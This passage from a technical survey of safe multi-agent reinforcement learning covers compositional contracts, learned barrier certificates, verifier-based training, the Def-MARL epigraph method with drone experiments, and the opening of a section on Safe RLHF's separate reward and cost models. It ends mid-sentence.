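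LiRA's shares are the same in every situation, unlike SafeDiSTL's, which change at each step. If the two delivery robots swapped roles, the one now carrying the urgent package would still bear the larger share. Cao and colleagues suggest letting the shares depend on the situation, but LiRA would then have to learn a function instead of a single number for each agent and constraint.

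## Components trained separately against contracts

Most of the methods so far train components using a measure of the whole system's behaviour, such as collisions in a simulator that runs every robot at once. This is impractical if the full system takes too many resources to run or if different companies build its parts. Engineers often split the requirement before training by giving each component a contract, which states what the component must guarantee and what it may assume about the others. If the contracts fit together, developers can train, test and replace each component on its own.

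*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the braking system receives the label "red". The contract for the neural network that reads the camera image is that it outputs "red" if the light is red. Together, the contracts imply that the car stops within three seconds of a red light. The network's contract is much harder to prove, so the paper proposes proving it only for regions around known images and using a monitor to catch inputs outside those regions.

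### Components that act in turn

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, extended it to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. In their main example, an agent must have at least a 0.95 probability of crossing a labyrinth without touching lava. Each component is a policy that crosses one room.

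A component's contract specifies a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit, and a minimum success probability p. The component may assume that it starts in an entry state. From every entry state, it must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. An average success probability of p across the entry states isn't enough, because the previous component determines which entry state the component starts in.

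A high-level model, a small Markov decision process, connects the contracts. Its states are the points where one component can hand over to another, and its actions are the components. Choosing a component leads to its exit with probability p and to a failure state otherwise. The developer can solve for the values of p.

Neary and colleagues prove that if every component meets its contract, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. In the model, the probability of completing a route is the product of its components' values of p. In the real labyrinth, each component succeeds with probability at least p from wherever the previous one stopped, so the route is at least as likely to succeed as in the model. Summing over the routes the plan might take gives the result.

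To set the targets, the method finds the values of p with the smallest sum for which some plan reaches 0.95. Suppose three components must succeed one after another:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ ≥ 0.95

The sum is smallest when all three are equal, at the cube root of 0.95, or about 0.983, so each component may fail about 1.7% of the time. If the first component stops improving at 0.97, the other two must satisfy p₂ × p₃ ≥ 0.95/0.97, so each needs about 0.990 and may fail only about 1% of the time. If the first component stops at 0.94, the product stays below 0.95 even if the other two never fail.

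The algorithm makes such revisions automatically. After each round of training, it estimates the trained component's success probability from test runs and solves for the targets again, this time minimising the total gap between the targets and the current estimates. A component's target can't fall below its current estimate, and once the component has used up its training budget, the target can't exceed that estimate either. The algorithm then trains the component with the largest gap. It stops when the predicted success of the whole system is high enough or when no set of targets would work.

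The total gap is only a rough guide to the training still needed. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts the same as going from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first change halves the number of failures.

In the main experiment, each of the agent's actions had a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different action. The shortest route used four components and passed through rooms with lava. Two had targets of 1.0, presumably because they had already reached that level in tests, so the other two needed about 0.97 each. One of these reached only 0.88 after its allotted 500,000 steps. The route could then succeed at most 88% of the time, so the planner switched to a longer route without lava. This route used five other components with targets of about 0.99 each (the fifth root of 0.95), and the system met its requirement.

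The whole process took fewer than two million training steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy trained on the entire labyrinth. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair because their method receives the entry and exit conditions in advance. In a version where the agent rolls a ball through the labyrinth, their method succeeded after 450,000 steps, while a single policy was still failing after 13 million.

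Contracts also make components reusable. Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths and trained on them in order. By the fourth labyrinth, they already had a trained component for every room on the chosen route. Before the agent had taken a step there, the model predicted that the system would meet the requirement. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) demonstrates a compositional method on a wheeled ground robot but leaves teams of robots to future work.

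These contracts treat touching lava and running out of time as the same kind of failure, which is a weakness for safety. A system that succeeds 95% of the time could touch lava in all of the remaining 5%. A developer who tolerates delays more than accidents would need a separate limit for each.

### Components that act at the same time

In the labyrinth, only one component acts at a time. When several act at once, each can change the others' situation at every step. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) handles this by training each component in a game against an opponent that controls its neighbours and may choose any behaviour the contract's assumption allows.

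Each component receives only a coarse description of its neighbours, such as whether a queue is short or long, and trains in a game against an opponent. In each step, the opponent picks a description, the component picks an action, and the opponent picks the worst exact state that fits the description. The component learns the policy with the highest probability of meeting its requirement against this opponent. A neighbour can later change its policy without invalidating the result, as long as it still meets its contract.

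One of their experiments has 16 rooms in a ring, each with a heater. Every room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 at some point. If T is a room's temperature, L and R are its neighbours' temperatures and u is the heater's power, from 0 to 1, their equations simplify to:

next T = 0.055·T + 0.45·(L + R) − 0.045 + 0.09·(50 − T)·u

If all three rooms are between 17 and 23 degrees, running the heater at one-third power puts the middle room between 17.2 and 22.7 at the next step. But if both neighbours are at 10 degrees, the middle room falls below 13 even with its heater at full power. We can therefore guarantee that each room stays in its range only by assuming that its neighbours stay in theirs.

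Kazemi and colleagues use induction over time steps to keep this argument from being circular. If every contract says only that a room stays in range as long as its neighbours do, the contracts hold even when all 16 rooms are at 10 degrees, because every assumption is false. Suppose instead that all the rooms start in range. If they are all in range at one step, the calculation above shows that they can all be in range at the next. No room can be the first to leave its range, because its neighbours were still in theirs at the step before. The argument requires that all the rooms start in range and that each guarantee covers one step more than its assumption.

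Induction works for requirements that something bad never happens, because any failure has a first moment, but it doesn't work in the same way for requirements that something good eventually happens. For example, two people at a door could each meet the contract "if the other goes through, so do I" and still wait forever for the other to go first.

When outcomes are random, Kazemi and colleagues multiply the components' worst-case success probabilities to get a lower bound for the system. With nine components at 0.99 each, the bound is about 0.91. For the bound to reach 0.95, each component would need about 0.994.

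One of their corollaries extends this bound to requirements without a deadline, where the bound can fail. Suppose each person at the door has a 10% chance of going through immediately and otherwise waits for the other. Each is certain to go through if the other eventually does, so the corollary gives a bound of 1 × 1 = 1. But both get through only if at least one goes immediately, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

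Kazemi and colleagues also tested their method on a traffic network, where the requirement has a deadline, so this problem doesn't arise. The network has nine intersections in a three-by-three grid. For 100 steps, no more than 20 cars may queue behind the light at each intersection. Neighbouring controllers share only whether their queues have fewer than 10 cars, 10 to 20, or more than 20. Each controller trains on the assumption that its neighbours' queues stay within their limits.

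The intersections are alike, so Kazemi and colleagues could reduce the training, which took 100 minutes on a laptop. They tested the policies from each stage of training in 1,000 simulations. They plot the success rates but don't state a final figure in the text.

The experiment shows that the method can train controllers for a network without a central controller. It doesn't confirm the guarantee, because the simulations measured how often the controllers succeeded together rather than how each performed against its worst permitted neighbours. The convergence theorem behind the training method also requires a separate stored value for every combination of state and action. For traffic, Kazemi and colleagues approximated these values with a neural network, so multiplying the approximations does not give a proven bound.

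Training against the worst permitted neighbour can also make a policy too cautious. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses probabilistic contracts, in which each of two agents assumes that the other meets its requirement with at least a given probability. These contracts rule out some of the worst cases and give a lower bound on the agents' joint reward.

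Some systems don't need circular assumptions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) considers a line of cars that must keep gaps of more than 0 but less than 200 metres. Each car has a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. Without an assumption about the car behind, no shield could guarantee that a car in the middle would avoid the car in front, because a collision from behind could leave it out of control. Brorholt and colleagues therefore compute each shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit the car it protects. The last car needs no such assumption because nothing is behind it, so the proof can start there and move forward one car at a time. In their case studies, computing a separate shield for each agent reduced the computation time from hours to seconds.

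### Contracts for teams with different abilities

In the methods above, the developer decides in advance which component each contract applies to. This is difficult when agents have different abilities that become clear only during training. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the labyrinth method to also assign each contract to an agent.

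Their main example is a maze in which three agents move like a chess king, knight and rook. The agents must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Some gates open only while different agents hold down different plates.

The developer supplies a diagram of the events that complete the task and the orders in which they can happen. The method then creates one contract for each event. If the team has to press the yellow plate twice, the two presses count as separate events, so a different agent can be responsible for each.

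Each contract specifies a time limit, a minimum success probability and a rule for choosing the next event. It also includes a tracker with three states: the event may be needed later, can happen now, or is no longer needed. Klukas and Neary prove that running all the trackers together reproduces the original diagram exactly if the diagram has a single end point that is reachable from everywhere. Splitting the task therefore doesn't change it, and the developer doesn't have to search for a split that works.

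In each round, an optimiser chooses an agent and a target probability for every event in its plan, minimising the total improvement required. The algorithm then trains up to ten of the policies that fall short of their targets, tests each in 128 runs and repeats the optimisation.

In the maze, the planner first chose an upper path. After about 940,000 training steps, the king pressed the first plate in only 1% of tests and reached the throne in 55%. The planner then switched to a lower path and reassigned several plates among the three pieces. On the lower path, the king eventually reached the throne in 99% of tests. The final estimates for the listed events ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, and their product is about 0.96. Klukas and Neary report only one run of the complete team, which succeeded.

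They tested the method more thoroughly on three other grid-world tasks. Two involve pressing buttons in the right order, and in the third, two cooks prepare soup. They report 100% success on all three tasks, using five random seeds per task and 50 final tests per seed. The three baselines were less consistent. One trained agents on the full task, one split the task in a fixed way, and one chose among ten ways of splitting it. The table shows median training times over three seeds in a separate, shorter test.

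| Task | Contract method | Three baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.1 s | 10.2–10.8 s |
| Four Buttons | 1.9 s | 14.1–15.7 s |
| Asymmetric Advantages (cooking) | 132 s | 1,369–1,447 s |

The baselines took roughly 7 to 11 times as long as the contract method, but contracts may not be the reason. The contract method stored its policies in tables, whereas the baselines trained neural networks with a different algorithm. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their test can't separate these effects. The test also stopped after a set amount of training instead of measuring how long each method took to succeed.

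A more serious limitation for joint safety is that the method works on one event at a time and assumes that idle agents don't interfere with active ones. In the chess maze, agents can share a square, so they can't collide or block each other. This removes the kind of interaction that made the two cars at the junction unsafe. Klukas and Neary list relaxing both restrictions as future work.

### Finding contracts and checking them

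Someone still has to decide what goes into the contracts, which Păsăreanu and colleagues say is typically a difficult manual process. Neary and colleagues take the entry and exit conditions as given, and Brorholt and colleagues do the same with the guarantees. Klukas and Neary automate the split, but the developer must still supply the diagram of events and specify which states count as each event.

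Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) point out in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that designing circular contracts is much harder than using existing ones. Their method searches for such contracts automatically by measuring how far the current assumptions and guarantees are from fitting together, then adjusting the contracts to reduce this mismatch. The mismatch is a convex function for the contracts they consider, so the search doesn't get stuck in a poor local solution. But the method applies to linear systems, not to neural networks in general.

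Contracts that are too strict can reduce performance, as equal power caps did in the circuit example. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1, and the team earns the most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. A contract that requires agent 2 always to choose 0 lets agent 1 choose 1 safely.

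This contract is also too strict if the team would sometimes earn more with the roles reversed. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of contracts, check each contract's promises together, and let the agents learn which contract earns the most reward. Because the check comes first, the agents stay safe while they try different contracts. They can find the best safe policy only if some contract in the library allows it.

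For contracts based on probabilities, developers also have to show that each component meets its target. Neary and colleagues estimated success from 300 runs per component. Suppose a component succeeds in 295 of them, matching the target of 0.983 from the three-component example. A standard calculation then shows with 95% confidence only that its true success probability is above about 0.965. Multiplying three such lower bounds gives about 0.90, well below the required 0.95. The algorithm also stops as soon as its estimates are high enough, which makes it more likely to stop on estimates that are too high by chance.

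More runs reduce the random error, but they still measure an average over randomly chosen entry states, while the theorem needs a success probability that holds from every entry state. Suppose a component succeeds 99% of the time from each of nine entry states and 50% of the time from a tenth. Its average success rate is about 94%, but it will succeed only half the time if the previous component always stops at the tenth.

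In the labyrinth experiments, the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones, so these errors seem to have been small there. Neary and colleagues still call their estimates rough, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many possible entry states. Klukas and Neary also say that their 128 test runs don't certify the worst case, and that certifying it would require bounds that hold for every entry state.

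## Controllers trained together with a learned safety certificate

The contracts in the previous section needed success probabilities that hold from every entry state, but test runs could only provide averages. Control engineers make claims about every state using a safety certificate, a function that proves a system stays out of dangerous states if certain conditions hold at every relevant state. Writing one by hand for a complicated robot is very difficult, so researchers have begun to train a neural network as the certificate, alongside the controllers.

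### What a barrier function proves

The usual certificate for safety is a barrier function, h, which gives each state s a number. It must meet three conditions:

1. h(s) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. h(s) < 0 at every dangerous state.
3. Wherever h(s) ≥ 0, h falls no faster than k·h(s) per second, for some constant k > 0.

Under the third condition, h can fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 and never reaches a dangerous state, because h is negative in all of them.

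Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 1, and let k = 0.5. At 5 m from the wall, h is 4 and the robot may approach at up to kh = 2 m/s. At 2 m, it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 1 m, it has to stop approaching.

Real vehicles need time to brake, which makes h harder to find. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can slow by 5 m/s every second needs 10 m to stop. If it is 6 m from the wall, no action can prevent a crash. A valid h must already be negative there, so it has to depend on speed as well as distance.

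### One barrier function for each agent

*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own barrier function and its own policy. Both networks receive only the agent's own state and the states of neighbours within a certain radius, which was ten times the safe distance in the experiments. A single barrier function for the whole team would need every agent's state as input, and developers would have to train a new one whenever the team changed size.

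Local functions are enough to keep the whole team safe. If two agents came too close, each would see the other, so each would be in a dangerous state with a negative h. But if every agent's h meets the three conditions, no agent's h can become negative. Equivalently, the smallest of the agents' h values is a barrier function for the team.

The agents still depend on one another through the third condition, because an agent's h also changes when its neighbours move. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 1 m/s each, and the condition lets the gap between them close at no more than 1.5 m/s. Both could slow to 0.75 m/s, or one could slow to 0.5 m/s while the other stays at 1 m/s. Qin and colleagues describe the conditions as a contract among the agents. The heating contracts in the previous section covered any neighbour that met its contract, whereas these conditions need to hold only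 for the neighbours' actual policies. If a developer replaces one robot's controller, the other robots' certificates may no longer be valid.

The proof also needs h to change continuously when a neighbour comes into view. Qin and colleagues point out that h may have no derivative at such moments, and they cite a theorem that allows for kinks in h but not jumps. If a fast robot appears at the edge of the radius and h drops at once from 0.2 to −0.1, the agent can end up in danger even if the third condition holds at every other moment.

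### Training the two networks together

During training, the agents move around a simulator using their current policies, with a random action 5% of the time. Each state they visit adds to the safety loss according to its type:

- Starting state: max(0, m − h)
- Dangerous state: max(0, m + h)
- State with h ≥ 0: max(0, m − (rate of change of h) − k·h)

The margin m is 0.01. Suppose k = 1 and h falls from 0.30 to 0.24 in a tenth of a second. The rate of change is −0.6 per second, but the condition requires at least −0.3, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.31. Training can reduce this loss by changing the policy so that the agent brakes earlier, or by reshaping h. The first two terms prevent trivial solutions, such as an h equal to 1 everywhere, which would never fall but would be positive at dangerous states.

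A second loss, with a fixed weight of 0.1, keeps each action close to the one a conventional controller would take to steer towards the goal. The method therefore trades safety against progress at a fixed rate, like the penalties in the first section, and relies on the certificate for its guarantee.

Both networks process each neighbour's state with the same layer and keep only the largest value of each resulting feature. They can therefore handle any number of neighbours, and the neighbours' order doesn't affect the output. This let Qin and colleagues train 8 agents and copy their networks to as many as 1,024 agents.

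The method also includes a correction step for use after training. If an agent's next action would break the third condition, the agent adjusts the action by gradient descent until it satisfies the condition or reaches a limit on attempts. The table shows the safety rate for drones flying through a maze and a tunnel, with and without this correction.

| Drones | Maze, corrected | Maze, uncorrected | Tunnel, corrected | Tunnel, uncorrected |
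|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% | 99.88% | 98.66% |
| 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% | 99.46% | 97.27% |

The safety rate is the average share of time that an agent spends outside the dangerous set, so even a rate near 100% can leave several agents of a large team in danger at once. With 1,024 drones in the maze, a rate of 99.56% means that, on average, about 4.5 drones were too close to something at any given moment, compared with about 27 without the correction. By the paper's definition, a team is safe only if every agent is safe all the time, and the largest teams did not meet that standard.

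Still, the method scaled to larger teams much better than its competitors. With 32 agents, three other multi-agent learning methods had far lower safety rates, although two of them had no access to the equations of motion and were given 1,000 times as much data to compensate. An earlier method with a hand-designed barrier function would have taken more than 70 hours to simulate one run of 32 drones, compared with about 200 seconds for the learned one. The space grew with the number of agents, which kept the density similar, so these tests don't show what would happen in a more crowded maze.

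### Why a small loss is not a proof

Qin and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to states where the conditions don't hold, even though they hold on all the training samples. A control barrier function (CBF) proves safety only if there are no such states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that penalising violations at sampled states does not by itself produce a certificate. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists certificate learning as a method that guarantees safety in theory but not in practice.

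Checking more samples helps only slowly. A developer who checks a million randomly chosen states and finds no violation can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in a million states violate the conditions. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 drones visits about a million states, so it could still include three violations.

Qin and colleagues prove a statistical bound of this kind. If the conditions hold with some margin on every run sampled for training, they will probably hold on new runs from the same distribution. But changing the policies changes which states the agents visit, so the method collects new data after every update. Qin and colleagues argue that the mismatch between the data and the states visited becomes negligible once training settles, but they leave a proof to future work.

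### Training against a verifier

The standard fix is to add a verifier, a program that searches the entire state space for violations. A learner trains the policy and the certificate until the loss on its samples is zero, and the verifier then checks them. If the verifier finds a counterexample, meaning a state that violates a condition, the learner adds that state or points near it to the training data and trains again. If the verifier finds none, the certificate is proved valid, but the loop may never reach that point.

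Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, used this loop for a chain of policies that act one after another, like those in the labyrinth. Their method, CLAPS, handles random disturbances. It uses a reach-avoid certificate, which covers both reaching a target and avoiding danger on the way. This is a function V for which, unlike h, low values are good:

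- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least M at every dangerous state, where M is greater than 1.
- At every state outside the target where V is at most M, the expected value of V at the next step is lower by at least a fixed amount.

V starts at 1 or less and its expected value never rises. If V had more than a 1/M chance of reaching M, its expected value would exceed 1, so the probability of reaching a dangerous state is at most 1/M. V can't fall forever without becoming negative, so a run that avoids danger must eventually reach the target. The probability of success is therefore at least 1 − 1/M, or 75% when M = 4.

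Žikelić and colleagues improved this bound by using the limit on how much V can rise in one step. If V needs at least N steps to reach M, and its expected value after each step is at most r times its current value, then the probability of failure is at most rᴺ/M. In an example with M = 100 and r = 0.99, the guaranteed success rate rises from 99% to 99.87%. This matters for a chain of policies because their failure probabilities add up.

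Because there are infinitely many states, the verifier checks the expected fall in V only at the points of a grid and requires it to exceed a safety margin. The margin is large enough to cover any change in V, the policy or the system's motion between grid points, so the condition also holds between them. The verifier checks the other conditions with interval analysis.

CLAPS was tested on an agent that crosses a three-by-three arrangement of rooms without touching the walls. The state is just the agent's two coordinates, and random noise disturbs each step. A single policy trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier could prove nothing about it. CLAPS split the task into journeys between rooms, allowed up to four hours of computation for each, and looked for the route with the highest proved probability of success. The best route used three policies with proved success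 rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route.

Unlike the estimates for the labyrinth, these figures hold from every state in each policy's entry region. But 33% is far too low for most safety requirements. The policies are probably much safer than that, since none of the runs shown in the paper touched a wall. For three policies to guarantee 95% together, each would need the 98.3% from the previous section's example, which requires an M of about 59 under the simpler bound.

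### A verified spacecraft controller

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied the same loop to a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The state has four variables, which give the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane. The spacecraft has to reach a square 0.7 m wide around its target while staying below a speed limit of about 0.2 m/s, which rises slightly with distance from the target.

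This system has no random noise, so the certificate V can prove success outright instead of giving a probability. V must be at most 1 at the starting states and above 1 at the dangerous states. From any state outside the goal where V is at most 1, V must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step. A run that starts with V at or below 1 therefore can't reach a dangerous state, and because V can't keep falling forever, the run must eventually reach the goal.

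Mandal and colleagues first trained docking controllers of several sizes without a certificate and simulated each one 4,000 times. A controller with two layers of 64 units obeyed the speed limit in every run, but one with two layers of 32 did so in only 5% of runs and one with two layers of 200 in 92%. Even 4,000 safe runs show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.075%. Checking whole runs with a verifier was impractical, because docking took at least 50 steps on average and the verifier would have needed a copy of the network for each step. A certificate avoids this problem because its conditions involve only one step at a time.

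For the verified versions, they used a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30, about 1,700 parameters in total. Even with networks this small, the basic method produced a valid certificate only once, for the smallest set of starting positions. They then set the values of V by hand in the goal and in the dangerous region, so the network had to learn only the values in between. Within the 12-hour limit, this worked for starting positions up to 3 m from the target in each direction, but not for 4 m or 5 m.

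To go further, they chained the controllers outwards from the goal. Each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous controller takes over. The table shows their longest chain, with five attempts at each stage.

| Stage | Starting positions (each direction) | Successful attempts | Total time, fastest | Total time, average |
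|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 m | 2 of 5 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h |
| 2 | Up to 5 m | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h |
| 3 | Up to 7 m | 5 of 5 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h |
| 4 | Up to 9 m | 5 of 5 | 3.6 h | 4.4 h |
| 5 | Up to 11 m | 5 of 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h |

The totals count only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage, so a developer without the computers to run five attempts in parallel would need much longer. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that nothing disturbs the spacecraft.

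### Certificates for many agents

In both of these verified examples, only one agent moves at a time, and its state has at most four variables. A drone in the experiments of Qin and colleagues has eight, so a drone that sees seven neighbours must account for 64. Grids grow with the number of variables as quickly as the boxes did in the cart example, and soon become too large to check. The learned certificates that cover hundreds of agents are therefore unverified.

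A certificate for one neighbourhood could in principle cover a team of any size. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* describes GCBF+, a later method that represents agents and obstacles as a graph. Its developers proved that any function meeting their conditions keeps a team of any size safe. But they did not verify that their trained network meets those conditions, so the evidence that the network works for larger teams comes from experiments.

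A further difficulty arises when an agent has several neighbours, because it needs one action that satisfies the limits imposed by all of them. For example, a robot in a narrow corridor with another robot approaching from each side could back away from either one, but not from both. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* treats the existence of a suitable action as a separate question and assumes that one exists. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers reach-avoid certificates for systems whose parts affect one another.

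Barrier functions can also constrain policies within a larger training scheme. In *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025), a high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, and a low-level policy carries it out under barrier constraints that apply at every moment rather than on average. Ahmad and colleagues say this guarantees safety during training and use. They report success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated road networks with conflicting routes.

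### Zero violations without a multiplier

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) sets the same strict requirement but does not try to verify the result. Its method, Def-MARL, defines safety as zero violation, meaning that no agent may enter a dangerous state at any step.

Lagrange multipliers work badly with this definition. A multiplier falls only when the cost is below its limit, which can't happen if the limit is zero and the cost can't be negative. Every accident during training, including those due to random exploration, therefore raises the multiplier permanently. The safety part of the gradient grows in proportion to the multiplier, and the updates become large and erratic. This problem is different from the oscillation described earlier, which damping can reduce. The theorem by Paternain and colleagues on the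 duality gap also doesn't apply when the limit is zero, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit.

Def-MARL uses the epigraph form of the problem, which replaces the multiplier with a budget. Let J be the team's task loss, such as its total distance from the goals, and let v be the worst violation by any agent at any time, which is positive if the run is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. For a budget z, training looks for the policy that minimises

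max(v, J − z)

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy is safe and keeps its task loss within the budget. The best safe policy is the one for the smallest z for which this holds.

Suppose a team can choose among three routes. The last three columns show the value of max(v, J − z) for different budgets.

| Route | Task loss J | Worst violation v | z = 6 | z = 8 | z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
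| A | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 8 | −0.1 | 2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 12 | −0.5 | 6 | 4 | −0.5 |

With a budget of 6, the lowest value is 0.2, so no safe route fits within the budget. The smallest budget that works is 8, which gives route B, the best safe choice. With a budget of 20, every route fits, and route C, the safest, has the lowest value.

The budget z is subtracted from the loss instead of multiplying the violation, so a large z doesn't enlarge the gradient. Minimising the maximum can also find solutions that a weighted sum misses. For example, no fixed weight could solve the first section's problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. With z set to 0.866, the maximum of sin x − 0.5 and cos x − z reaches its lowest value, zero, at the correct solution, x = π/6.

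### Dividing the problem among agents

During training, Def-MARL draws budgets at random and gives them to the policies as input, so the policies learn how to behave under each one. At each step of a run, the budget falls by that step's task loss. A central trainer also fits one network to predict the team's future task loss and another to use each agent's observations to predict that agent's worst future violation.

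After training, the team has to find the smallest safe budget without a central computer. Zhang and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that the agents can divide this work. Each agent searches for the smallest budget at which its own predicted violation is zero or less, which doesn't require the prediction of the team's task loss. The team then adopts the largest of these budgets. If three drones need budgets of 8, 11 and 9, they all use 11.

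If the predicted violations were exact, they would amount to a safety certificate. The worst violation still to come can't increase as a run goes on, so with its sign reversed it would meet all three conditions for a barrier function. But the predictions come from an unverified trained network. To allow for errors, Def-MARL scores every safe state at −0.5 or less and every dangerous state at 0.5 or more, and the agents aim for a predicted violation of −0.4 or less. In a task where three agents form a line, a threshold of 0 kept 93.4% of agents safe, −0.4 kept 98.6% safe and −0.5 kept all of them safe. The stricter thresholds slightly increased the task loss.

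### Results in simulation and on drones

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks. They measured the share of agents that stayed safe for an entire run, which is a much stricter test than the share of time agents were safe. In the six tasks with three moving agents, 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe, so the target of zero violations was not met. In the tasks with the lowest safety rate, about 2% to 6% of runs included an unsafe agent.

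Def-MARL combined safety with good performance more consistently than the other methods, and it used the same settings for every task. The other methods' results depended heavily on their settings. In a task where three agents pass through a corridor to reach three goals, the team left one agent behind when penalties were weak, and all three agents ignored the goals when penalties were strong.

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about adaptive multipliers. In the published code for MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier changes so slowly that it stays close to its starting value. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two starting values, which are in effect two more fixed penalties. They also tested a version with a much faster multiplier. This version had the worst results in the six tasks with moving agents, and its training was much less stable than Def-MARL's, as their argument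 about zero limits implies.

The central trainer ran out of memory with more than 16 agents, but the trained policies worked in larger teams. After training with 8 agents, and at the same density, 99.8% of agents stayed safe in teams of 32 and 99.5% in teams of 512, which leaves two or three unsafe agents in a typical run of the largest teams. In tests with three agents, it made little difference whether the agents agreed on the largest budget or each used its own. The main experiments therefore left out this communication, although the proof that the agents can divide the problem doesn't cover that case.

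The policies were also tested in flight on small Crazyflie drones and compared with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using equations for the drones' motion. Each method had 16 runs per task. In the first task, three drones had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. In the second, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it.

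| Method | Corridor: safe and successful | Inspection: safe runs | Inspection: steps with target out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 100% | 85.5 |
| Central planner | 0% | 100% | 206 |
| Separate planners | 62.5% | 43.75% | 251 |

The central planner failed in the corridor because it sent only the drone closest to the goals. When the researchers assigned a goal to each drone in advance, the planner's success rate rose to 87.5%. The separate planners already had assigned goals in this task, but each had to predict what the other drones would do, and the drones sometimes came too close together. With Def-MARL, the drones learned to go through the corridor one at a time, and a group of seven also passed through safely in all nine attempts. When watching a target, the drones learned to wait on opposite sides of an obstacle so that one could always take over.

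These are among the few tests of jointly trained controllers on real hardware, but they are small. With 16 successes in 16 runs, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 83%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory guarantees safety only if training produces the optimal policy and exact predictions, and that it leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

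## A language model trained against a learned measure of harm

For the drones in the previous section, danger had a precise definition, such as coming too close to another drone, but nobody has a formula for whether a language model's answer is harmful. Developers instead train a second model on human judgements to estimate harm, then train the language model to keep that estimate within a limit. Any guarantee about the estimate applies to real harm only if the estimate is accurate.

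*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, and most later work builds on it. The method starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer is a single action.

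A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities separately. The workers first labelled each answer safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

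### The cost model and the constraint

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The cost model C gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which workers ranked answer a as more harmful than answer b, its loss is:

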